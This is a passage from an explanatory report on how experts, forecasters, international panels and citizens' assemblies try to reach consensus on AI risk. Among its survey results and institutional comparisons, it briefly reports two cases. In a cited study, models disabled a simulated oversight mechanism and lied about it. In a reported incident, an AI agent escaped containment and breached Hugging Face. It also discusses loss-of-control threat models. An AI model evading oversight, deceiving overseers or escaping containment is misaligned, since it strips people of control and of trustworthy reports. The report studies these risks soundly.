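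The researchers asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24, which provides a partial check on specialists' attachment to their own subjects. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent. Both also scored near the top for severity, so that attachment probably does not explain their high ranking. But overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns and only 20th for severity. No risk was a top-three concern for even a third of the experts.

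The number of experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The researchers had set a minimum of ten. In a group of 34, one expert changing a rating from 100 to 0 percent would lower the mean by almost three percentage points. Under pragmatic mitigations, that would lower environmental harm from 12 to about 9 percent and remove it from the five risks above 10 percent. The same change would lower the mean by less than one point among the 120 experts who rated dangerous capabilities.

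The answers also reflect what the panelists knew in late 2025. The following July, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. We don't know how the panelists would have voted after that. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the survey as AI improves.

### What outsiders can check

The researchers have published their data, the full severity scale, the definitions of all 24 risks and a selection of the experts' comments. A critic who thinks 10 percent is the wrong threshold can count the risks above 5 or 15 percent. Someone who suspects that a few extreme answers drive an average can check the spread, and anyone can compare the published markers of agreement with the three versions of the rule. NIH's consensus panels gave critics much less information for checking their conclusions.

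Most of the experts are named, many of them as coauthors, but their answers are anonymous. Anonymity protects experts who disagree with their employers or colleagues, but it also prevents critics from asking the expert who gave a particular rating what they meant by it. Reanalysis also cannot recover information the researchers did not collect. The experts never divided their catastrophic points between deaths and money, specified a common set of mitigations or estimated the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

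Outsiders can also compare the survey with the conclusions drawn from it. MIT's public summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that "Experts point to three implications", among them that AI companies need enforceable rules. Many of the panelists may well support new rules, and some said so in their comments, but the researchers never put the three implications to a vote. The survey also did not ask the experts which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The summary adds that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper cites American guidelines on dam safety for a similar claim. That comparison is reasonable for a disaster that kills a million people, but much less so for $100 billion in accumulated losses from fraud.

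## Forecasters and AI specialists try to resolve their disagreement

The experts in the Delphi study could read one another's anonymous comments but did not have to debate them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict events, recruited 22 people to debate AI risk for eight weeks, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. The institute ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the end, the median "concerned" participant gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.12 percent.

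### The tournament that came first

The institute had already tried this on a larger scale. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The tournament rewarded participants for writing arguments that persuaded others. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

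Critics of the tournament suspected that many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, or that the wrong experts had presented them. The 2023 project partly tested those explanations. For the skeptical group, the researchers chose nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. For the concerned group, they looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists likely to put it above 10 percent, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation funding the project. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the 20 and 0.12 percent estimates show how far apart the two groups were, but not how many experts hold each view.

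### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics began by reading the case for AI risk, and most of them later questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

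Hardly anyone adopted the other group's view. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, rather than to anything a skeptic had told them. One skeptic doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

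Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. In a closing survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments was much like the other side's own list. This similarity is decent evidence, although the researchers judged it themselves and some participants still felt misunderstood.

Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on their own disputes report more changes of belief than the forecasters did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. But some of those scientists had run new studies together, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments and news events to go on.

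### Questions that might change minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Nearly all concerned events before 2030. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and then the chance of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

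To measure a question's value to one person, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer should improve that person's forecast. If *q* is the person's present probability of catastrophe and *p* the probability after learning the answer, the expected improvement is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

They calculated this for a yes answer and for a no answer, weighted each result by how likely the person thought that answer was, and added the two. They then compared the total with the value of a perfect question, one that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. A question about a frightening event can score badly on this measure if nobody expects the event. The median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1.3 percent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, but the skeptics thought this so unlikely that the question had almost no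 value for them.

Some popular topics scored zero for the median member of both groups, including whether American economic growth would average 4 percent and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. The best short-term question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's would not change. The skeptics cared more about what superforecasters would think in 2030.

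Rosenberg and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence. If so, a public statement on AI risk written by members of one camp will do little to persuade the other, even if the procedure for writing it is good.

### One question, worked through

The question that did most to bring the groups closer together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This was the best short-term question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

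The researchers used a pair with the aliases Yael (concerned) and Blake (skeptical) as their example. Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5 percent, and Blake put it at 15 percent.

| | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

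Bayes's rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false).

Yael's answers imply a 42 percent chance of a yes if a catastrophe is coming and a 28 percent chance if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.48. Yael starts at a probability of 22.9 percent, or odds of 0.297. A yes multiplies those odds by 1.48 to give 0.44, a probability of 30.5 percent. Blake's ratio is only about 1.1. To reach Yael's starting probability, Blake would need evidence with a ratio of about 150.

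The gap between the two in percentage points would therefore grow after a yes and shrink only after a no, when Yael would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance of a yes. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale they use to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35 percent.

Even that small gain depends on whose forecast of METR's finding is right. If Yael's own forecast of 31.5 percent is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a person with consistent beliefs cannot expect evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction. One skeptic discovered this during the project after guessing that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50 percent chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic realized that the forecast was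 probably too low already and raised it tenfold.

The same logic limits how much any question could be expected to change people's forecasts. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. The results also don't show that short-term events explain only 5 percent of the dispute, because the researchers never asked how people would respond to several answers at once. With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of questions could be due to chance.

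### What counted as a catastrophe

The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition leaves out some futures that many people would call catastrophic. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to the possibility that AI takes control but people survive.

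The participants also answered questions about less extreme outcomes, some of them over the next thousand years:

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes the death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one of the six between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
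| At least one of the six between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of the six in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The six outcomes were three routes to extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and two ways AI could make life miserable in a typical country. With the broader definition, the concerned group's estimate for this century is about five times the skeptics', instead of more than 150 times. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from about 20 to 27. How much of the dispute appears to be about definitions therefore depends on whether one compares ratios or percentage points.

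The concerned group and the skeptics gave similar probabilities of a catastrophe within a thousand years, at 40 and 30 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarizes this by saying that even some skeptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in that time. But the two groups probably had different catastrophes in mind. For this century, the concerned group put most of its probability on extinction, while the skeptics put most of theirs on widespread misery and gave each route to extinction a median probability of 0.03 percent or less.

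The main disagreement still passes Chalmers's test for a substantive one, because everyone had the same written definition, which specified "catastrophe" in deaths and dollars, and the medians remained more than a hundredfold apart. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, robotics to lag behind, and society to hold back some systems. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development and to act in the physical world through people and computers.

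The two groups also reasoned differently about long chains of events. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for anyone to survive. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 25 percent chance, the risk is about 0.1 percent. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95 percent chance, the risk is about 23 percent, because a single failure is enough to cause extinction. These figures are invented, but they are close to the two groups' first forecasts. Whether one failure would be enough depends on how the world's safeguards work, which a panel could examine one safeguard at a time.

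### Complaints about the wording

Definitions caused more trouble in the short-term questions. One was whether researchers would publish four examples of AI models "demonstrating convergent instrumental subgoals", which means seeking things like money or self-protection because they help with almost any goal. A participant replied that the answer depended entirely on who was judging, so the forecast was "essentially meaningless". On the METR question, a skeptic objected that the three abilities might be present in such a weak form that the answer would be "Yes, but only barely". When considering a yes, people who expect dangerous AI may picture something alarming, while skeptics picture something that only technically qualifies. The two groups would then seem to disagree about the evidence when they were imagining different events.

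The clearest case was a question about whether the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Ten participants thought this would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no change. One concerned participant, Stella, noticed that the rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. A yes answer would therefore mean that people had kept control of very powerful systems, and Stella's risk estimate would fall to 1 percent. Another, Vincent, took such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was near, and Vincent's estimate would rise to 60 percent.

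Even a perfectly worded question may leave people unsure what their number should express. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. People could reasonably say one in six if asked how confident they are of rolling a star, but four in six if asked whether a star could come up. Skeptics who wanted demonstrations and concerned participants who gave weight to theory may have treated the unknown sides differently. The two groups could have reported a range from what the evidence already supports to what it does not rule out.

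### How the forecasts have fared

Both sides have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had assigned a probability of only 9.7 percent to benchmark results that had since occurred.

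The 2023 participants also forecast whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematics problems by 2030. The list covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems, and a panel of experts must find that AI supplied the key steps. The skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent, so the skeptics will have made the better forecast if it happens.

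Participants expected the answer to have little effect on their views on risk. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20 percent after a yes and about 24 percent after a no, while the median skeptic expected no change. But people may not react as they predict. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts within weeks because governments had started to pay attention.

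The institute has since worked on narrower risks, including in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). In a forum exchange, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and specialists have so far been "relatively aligned" on the dangers of AI in biology and cybersecurity. Some of that work is unpublished, and agreement does not make the forecasts accurate. But the available evidence bears much more directly on what a model can help an attacker do now than on questions about 2100.

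## The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and proposals for a consensus body

The Forecasting Research Institute also contributed to a much larger project, a regular review of the evidence on AI that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts helped produce the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United Nations (UN) has since set up its own scientific panel. The report and the panel both summarize research for governments, and some researchers think AI needs another body to work out what the experts agree on.

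### Who controls the Safety Report

The British government hosted the summit and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, to chair the report. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. According to the UK government (2025), Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

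The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Countries nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording, including when the advisers cannot agree on a passage. Advisers who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice last updated in July 2025, still mentions this option.

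For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel then reviewed a full draft, as did a group of senior researchers, civil society organizations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to the panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

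The agreement rule is, in effect, Bengio's own judgment. This allows him to finish a text that 100 experts might never agree on, but readers have to trust him. NIH would have kept him off its neutral panels because he had published a position, as lead author of a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. His senior advisers differ widely in their views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who considers AI a "normal technology". But a disclaimer in the 2026 edition states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. Readers therefore cannot assume that 100 experts endorse any particular sentence.

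Advisers can get the report changed. According to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'*, Ireland objected to how early drafts of the first edition treated human rights, and the writers addressed this in later versions. An objection settled this way may not be visible in the published text, and its effect may not last. In 2026 the writers limited the report to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and left broader concerns, such as bias and privacy, to other bodies.

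The writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it to be of high quality. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) lists the criteria as originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Citing such work is sensible because journals are slow and companies hold much of the data, but it also means relying on companies for some facts about their own products. For example, the 2026 edition's estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it comes from OpenAI.

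The writers considered evidence published before December 2025, so the text was already two months old when it appeared. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concede in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year is not enough. They began publishing shorter "Key Updates" in 2025. The second, in Bengio, Busch and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management.

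### A disputed word and a disputed risk

The 2026 edition contains a chapter on whether AI threatens people's autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. They divide it into having one's own values ("authenticity") and being able to act on them ("agency"), and say both depend on competence, such as the ability to understand and plan. They report evidence on each part, including a study in which doctors who had worked with AI support for three months became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumors without it. In an experiment they cite, 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

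Near its end, the chapter acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings between people and AI. Someone could accept the tumor study and still deny that the doctors lost any autonomy, since they may have chosen to let software do the searching. Because the chapter divides autonomy into parts, this reader can set the word aside and still use the finding about competence. But the chapter says little about which rival definitions exist or which findings would stop counting as a loss of autonomy under them.

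The International AI Safety Report notes in a footnote that it uses "systemic risks" differently from the European Union's AI Act. In the report, the term covers risks from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. In the Act, it means the risk of large-scale harm from particular models. A model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk under the Act, while the report classes it as malicious use. Readers who know this will not mistake the difference in terms for a disagreement about the danger.

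The most disputed risk in the edition is loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The writers give no probability, but report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. They attribute the disagreement to different views on whether AI will be able to undermine human control, whether it will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy it where it has the opportunity.

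The writers cite a laboratory study in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. They also note that agents in late 2025 still failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. They conclude that current systems cannot cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant ways.

This is close to a meta-consensus, because both sides could accept the three questions and much of the evidence. The writers don't indicate how many experts hold each view. They cite six works for the claim that extinction is plausible and four for the claim that such catastrophes are not plausible, but these numbers don't measure opinion in the field. A survey like the Delphi study could have counted the experts on each side if it had used the same definition.

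### The UN's panel of 40

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The panel must report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed 40 experts from all regions, including two each from the United States and China, to serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

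The panel had published at least three documents by December 2026. The United Nations (2026) released the first, a preliminary report, on July 1, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. In September the panel issued a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. A third document, on how countries can build the capacity to benefit from AI, was out by November. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports the panel's finding that countries can benefit without developing frontier models. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for a second governmental meeting that May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

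The panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. In the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. This statement does not show which points, if any, members rejected, or how many members did so.

The panel's treatment of jobs shows why such details matter. It reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effect on jobs. That may be right, but the results could also differ because the studies cover different workers or use different methods. It would have been useful to hear from any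 labor economist on the panel who favored that explanation.

The UN panel's September brief defines loss of control differently from the Safety Report, although Bengio leads both bodies. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), control is lost under the brief's definition when people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. If an agent escaped from a test and attacked another company before its operators shut it down, this would not be a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because the operators regained control at a bearable cost. It could be argued that it was one under the UN panel's definition, since they had no reliable way to stop the agent. A minister who read only the two conclusions might think that scientists disagreed about the incident.

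The panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that AI would remain controllable.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes another of the panel's definitions. The July report describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio points out that elsewhere in the report, the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The objection is a good one because governments may copy the wording into laws that assign responsibility. The omission would not otherwise be a mistake, since a definition of cars need not mention carmakers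 either.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel has not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN body reviews or approves the findings. That protects the panel from UN officials, but it does not settle how independent its members are of the governments and companies they deal with.

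The UN panel is also not an independent check on the Safety Report. Bengio is involved in both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between panels drawn separately, like those in RAND's experiment with doctors.

### How the climate panel reaches agreement

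The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that commentators often compare the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC, which the UN set up in 1988, has completed six major assessments, roughly one every five years. Bommasani describes the IPCC's procedure as a model for AI.

Governments and organizations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts selects the authors, balancing disciplines, regions and institutions. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. They meet repeatedly, try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting, and put their drafts through several rounds of outside review. Where they still disagree, they can describe the alternative interpretations. Comments from dissenting authors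 and reviewers accompany the report.

They also use calibrated language, in which ordinary words stand for fixed ranges of probability. For example, "likely" means at least a 66 percent chance, and "unlikely" means at most a 33 percent chance. This prevents one author from using "likely" for 55 percent and another for 95.

Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line. They can demand changes, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The veto is better at preventing false statements than omissions. If a government objects to a blunt warning, the scientists may accept a vaguer sentence that is still true. Once governments endorse the summary, they are not supposed to reopen its findings in climate negotiations.

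Critics say the search for consensus makes the IPCC play down extreme outcomes. As Bommasani summarizes the argument, authors find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes backed by numerical estimates, so those get the most attention. Less likely but much worse outcomes get less attention, although policymakers need to know about them too. He adds that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks.

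Calibrated language could make this worse. The median members of the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, at 20 and 0.12 percent, could both call an AI catastrophe "unlikely", and readers of their joint statement would not learn how far apart they were. The IPCC has narrower terms for very small probabilities, but none of them would fit both estimates. The statement would have to give both numbers and explain why they differ.

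### Oxford's plan for the UN panel

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating over the UN panel, three researchers at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative proposed a different structure in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 countries would approve it. The experts could have no current direct ties to industry or government, and no significant indirect ones.

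Four working groups would publish findings every six months. One would try to produce an agreed definition of risk, covering misuse, malfunction and loss of control, and suggest thresholds for measuring it. Both the committee and the groups would be expected to include every credible position, which would make agreement easier and show readers where the uncertainty lay.

| | Who chooses the experts | Who has the last word on the text | How dissent can appear |
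|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | The chair appoints writers; countries and organizations nominate advisers | The chair | Footnote or appendix |
| UN panel | The General Assembly appoints members | The panel | General disclaimer |
| IPCC | Governments and organizations nominate; a bureau selects | Governments and scientists together, for the summary | Alternative interpretations and attached comments |
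| Oxford proposal | UN officials propose; the council approves | The council, by a two-thirds vote | Footnotes by any country on the council |

Morse and colleagues rejected the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report cannot wait for every government to agree. Under their plan, if the council had 40 countries, 27 could rewrite a passage over the experts' objections, and 14 could block the report. Morse and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to use a report they have approved. This is plausible, but the plan leaves out the scientists' veto, which is the IPCC's main protection against political rewriting. Limiting governments to footnotes would have kept some of the benefit of their involvement with less risk of such rewriting.

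The UN set up its AI panel as a single body of experts and gave no council of states the power to amend its findings. This makes it easier for the panel to report findings that governments dislike and for governments to ignore them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues that scientific panels lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

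### A consensus body at NeurIPS

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the Safety Report, distinguishes three tasks: researchers produce evidence, reviewers summarize it, and experts work out what they collectively conclude from it. He considers the Safety Report the best available summary, but argues that nobody does the third task for AI policy. The Safety Report can describe a consensus that already exists, but he does not think its writers have time to create one as well.

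He wrote before the UN formed its panel, so his claim of a "complete void" is out of date. Still, the panel's "broad consensus" is among only 40 people and does not show what thousands of other AI researchers think.

Bommasani's candidate is NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He thinks its openness would give a consensus legitimacy among researchers and its reputation would make outsiders take it seriously. He suggests three inexpensive pilots:

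- A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- For one year, a special track would invite papers that help build consensus, such as surveys of researchers' opinions and analyses of conflicting studies. It could also develop if-then agreements, in which people who disagree about whether AI will gain a dangerous ability settle what to do if it does.
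- The main program would include a debate on an unresolved question, with surveys of the community before and after the conference.

The surveys would be the most informative of these if the organizers asked the same people both times. Otherwise a change in the totals might mean only that different people had answered.

Bommasani's first example of a topic is the choice of evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some models to use evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which ones qualify. He wants them to judge which tests measure what they are supposed to, and how much each costs to run. They might also find that no adequate test exists for some danger, such as help with biological weapons. Politicians would still decide how much expense to impose on companies.

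The second topic is how to set the thresholds that determine which models or companies a rule covers. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers support thresholds based on computing power if governments design them well, others think computing power is a poor indicator of risk, and a third group would combine it with other measures. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but data on how people use a model may reveal more about its risks, though they are harder to get.

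A compromise that combines computing power with evaluations still has to specify how to combine them. Suppose one model used 2 × 10^26 operations and scores poorly on a test of hacking ability, while another used 5 × 10^25 and scores very well. A rule for models that exceed either limit would cover both models, while a rule for models that exceed both limits would cover neither. Two researchers could therefore endorse the same compromise and want opposite results. As with the blood-sugar limits for gestational diabetes, researchers can estimate what each threshold would catch, but somebody still has to decide which mistakes are worse.

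Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is outside the scope of a scientific conference. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and that its scope has always grown. He expects others to object that the field is too divided, since some experts have predicted that AI would replace all human labor by 2027 while others see it as an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and that opponents can often agree on better measurement or on how to reduce their uncertainty.

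His answer is convincing for evaluations, where the disputes are largely technical. It is less convincing for thresholds, which also depend on law, economics and the consequences of mistakes, because a conference of AI researchers has no special authority on those subjects. He also worries that rival consensus efforts would fragment opinion, but a second panel can usefully check the first, as one did in RAND's experiments.

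### Industry ties and the danger of delay

NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani acknowledges this and a possible problem with the makeup of the conference's leadership, but he thinks NeurIPS can manage these problems much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That comparison is weak because a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to somebody else, while a conference cannot excuse its sponsors and leaders from a process they finance and run.

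Excluding companies altogether also has drawbacks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. As a compromise, Morse and colleagues proposed that companies advise the expert committee through a separate council. Up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group, but none could sit on the committee that writes the annual report. Jacoby similarly advised NIH to let partisans testify but keep them off the panel.

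A more basic objection is that demanding evidence and agreement before acting can become an excuse for doing nothing. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), noting that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for stronger evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. A danger that has not yet materialized, or that only companies can study, will rarely meet the standard.

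The Safety Report's defenders can answer that it never recommends that governments wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and acting too late may leave society exposed. Casper helped write the 2026 edition, so he evidently does not object to reviewing evidence. But politicians can misuse even a careful account of disagreement, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the geneticists' dispute over radiation.

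A panel can make this harder by also asking its members what they would support now despite their disagreement. Casper and his coauthors suggest starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies disclose risks and report incidents. People could want that information whether or not they expect a catastrophe. A panel can also publish on a fixed date even if its members disagree. The UN panel produced its brief on the Hugging Face breach within about two months of the first reports, while the IPCC takes years to produce each assessment.

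## Citizens' panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's panel tell governments what scientists know. Since 2023 governments, universities and companies have also asked ordinary citizens for their views on AI, much as the Danish Board of Technology did with earlier technologies.

### Britain and Belgium

In November 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought together 12 people from across England, whom the Sortition Foundation had picked by lottery. They spent a week at the AI Fringe, a program of public events held alongside the first AI summit, which Britain hosted. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organized the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), an announcement by the panel's facilitators, Hopkins Van Mil.

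The panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023). In March 2024, Connected by Data (2024) reported that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. This is weak evidence, because the speakers were panel members, the facilitator and advisers to the project. Connected by Data, which organized the panel, still supports the idea and is now interim secretariat for Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance.

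Belgium's foreign ministry convened a larger panel in early 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union (EU). According to the presidency's official report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organizers invited about 16,200 people, half of them from less well-off groups, who volunteer less often. They chose 60 of the 1,170 who signed up, with extra places for people under 25. The citizens met for three weekends and received 320 euros each, and only three dropped out.

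The organizers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The citizens chose the subtopics. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), by two researchers who observed the panel, reports that it had more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consulting and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups.

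On the last day, the citizens voted on nine key messages. The official report gives no vote counts, but it says that almost everyone approved each message, and it prints the reasons of several people who didn't. One man agreed with the message about human oversight but abstained because he had been unable to take much part in the debate. The citizens were asked whether they agreed "to put this message in the report", so a citizen could say yes without believing the message.

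Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that the organizers used citizens to legitimize policies the EU had already chosen. They are too harsh in saying that the citizens' economic ideas were mostly about attracting private investment and keeping taxes low, since the citizens also suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining and warned that AI monopolies could endanger democracy. Their criticisms of procedure are more convincing. For example, they saw a moderator cut off a participant who asked why a session on military AI had often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel.

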